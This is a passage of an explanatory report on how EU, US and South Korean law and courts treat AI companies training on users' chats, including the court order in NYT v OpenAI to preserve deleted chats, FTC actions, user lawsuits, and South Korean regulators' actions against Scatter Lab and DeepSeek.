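White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, which European privacy regulators had also opposed. The member states added a rule that data with identifiers replaced or removed isn't personal for a recipient who can't identify the people in it. Lermen and colleagues showed that language models can match pseudonymous writing to real people, so fewer recipients may be able to rely on this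 rule.

None of this is law yet. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that the European Parliament's groups were still far apart in early October. Final negotiations can't begin until Parliament adopts a position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027. Rudl also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position, while noyb lists Germany as a supporter. Rudl's account is more specific, but the German objections it describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, so the vote doesn't show that Germany opposes easier AI training.

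### What California gives users

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a user's rights depend largely on their state. The California Consumer Privacy Act, one of the strongest state laws, requires larger companies to tell people, when they collect personal information, what they will use it for and how long they will keep it. Californians can ask for a copy of their information, correct it, have it deleted and stop a company from selling it.

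Each of these rights has limits that matter for training. A company that trains its own model on a chat hasn't sold the chat, so the right to stop sales doesn't apply. The right to deletion doesn't cover information the company has properly de-identified, and it has exceptions for legal duties and for internal uses the user would reasonably expect.

California law has made clear since January 2025 that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. Californians can therefore argue that a company must, on request, delete their information from a model as well as from its files. The company could not reliably do this without retraining the model.

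Californians can also limit the use of sensitive information, including health details. But this right doesn't apply if the company isn't using the information to infer characteristics about the person, and the law lets companies use sensitive information to improve their own services. A developer could argue that both exceptions cover training on the vet's letter. The law also treats the contents of emails and text messages as sensitive, but not when the company is the intended recipient, as it is when someone writes to a chatbot.

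California therefore doesn't require an opt-in for training, and probably doesn't require the opt-out that OpenAI and Anthropic offer. The best argument against a company would be that training isn't reasonably necessary and proportionate to a purpose the company has disclosed, as the act requires of every use of personal information. Only the state's attorney general and privacy agency can enforce that requirement, since individuals can sue under the act only over certain data breaches.

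### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024 it warned AI companies that they may break the law if they have promised to protect people's data, later start training on it, and tell people only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their policy.

Anthropic's 2025 change mostly avoided this problem, since the company announced it, showed users a screen and applied it to new and resumed chats. Resumed chats are a harder case, because continuing one could allow training on older messages that the user wrote when Anthropic trained only with permission. A regulator could also examine the screen's design, because a notice can mislead people even if its wording is accurate.

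The FTC has made companies delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and the algorithms it had developed with them. Such an order would cost a chatbot company far more than most fines.

In October 2026 CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for their privacy policies and for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC hasn't accused either company of breaking the law by training on user data, and the investigation may focus on safety.

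### Lawsuits by users

Because Californians can't sue under the state's privacy act over training, their lawyers have turned to older laws. One is a 1967 wiretapping law that requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording and allows damages of $5,000 per violation. Even a weak claim can become expensive for a company with millions of users.

In January 2025 a LinkedIn Premium customer sued the company, claiming that it had used private messages to train AI. LinkedIn had introduced a training setting that was on by default and updated its privacy policy only afterwards. The customer dropped the case nine days later, after LinkedIn showed the customer's lawyers evidence that it hadn't trained on private messages. The lawyers blamed the suspicion on LinkedIn's late and confusing explanations.

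In August 2025 a man who had never had an account with Otter.ai, a transcription service, sued the company over a meeting that its software had recorded. He claimed that Otter trained on the recording and left its customers to get other people's permission. In November customers of the design company Figma sued it, alleging that it trained on their designs through a setting that was on by default. Both cases were at an early stage at the end of 2025, and the allegations were unproven.

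### The order to keep deleted chats

The lawsuit that affected the most users' data was about copyright, not privacy. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles without permission. The newspaper wanted to examine ChatGPT's answers for copied text, and worried that people who had used ChatGPT to avoid paying for articles would delete the evidence.

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, including temporary chats and chats that users deleted. It also covered business customers who used OpenAI's API, unless they had a zero-retention agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments, but a higher judge upheld the order in June. Wang also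 refused a user's request to join the case to defend their own privacy.

OpenAI stored the data separately from its ordinary systems and said that only a small legal and security team could open it. The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI went back to deleting chats within 30 days. It still had to keep some of the data saved between April and September, so a chat that a user deleted in June 2025 might still have existed in October.

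A separate dispute concerned chats from December 2022 to November 2024. The newspaper first asked for 120 million of them, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then wanted to hand over only the conversations relevant to the case, arguing that more than 99.99 per cent of the sample was irrelevant. In November 2025 Wang ordered the company to remove identifying details and produce all 20 million, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The judges considered users' privacy sufficiently protected by the removal of those details and by a court order restricting who could read the chats.

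OpenAI held tens of billions of conversations, so any particular chat was unlikely to be in the sample. The risk for a regular user was larger. If there were 20 billion eligible chats, each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, and someone with 500 chats had a chance of

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39 per cent

of having at least one in the sample. Removing names wouldn't protect a person whose story identifies them, as the vet's does.

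OpenAI didn't break its deletion promise, which has an exception for legal duties. But few people who press "delete" would expect a newspaper's copyright claim to keep their chat in storage. Customers with zero-retention agreements were better protected, because OpenAI had no stored copy of their chats for a court to preserve. The order required OpenAI to store chats but did not authorise training on them. The lawsuit was still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance.

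### South Korea

South Korea's privacy regulator has twice dealt with AI training on what users wrote. In April 2021 it fined Scatter Lab, which made the Iruda chatbot, 103.3 million won, or about $93,000. People who logged in to the company's dating-advice apps had accepted a policy that mentioned developing new services, but the regulator decided that this wasn't consent to train a chatbot on their private messages. By the same reasoning, permission to "improve our services" would not be enough either.

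In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek withdrew its chatbot from South Korean app stores while the country's regulator investigated. The regulator found that DeepSeek trained on what users typed without giving them a way to refuse, and that it sent their prompts to another company in China without permission. In response, DeepSeek added an opt-out, and it returned to the app stores in late April, about ten weeks after leaving. Italy's earlier ban on ChatGPT had led to a similar opt-out form for users within a month, long before Italy imposed a fine. A court later annulled the fine.
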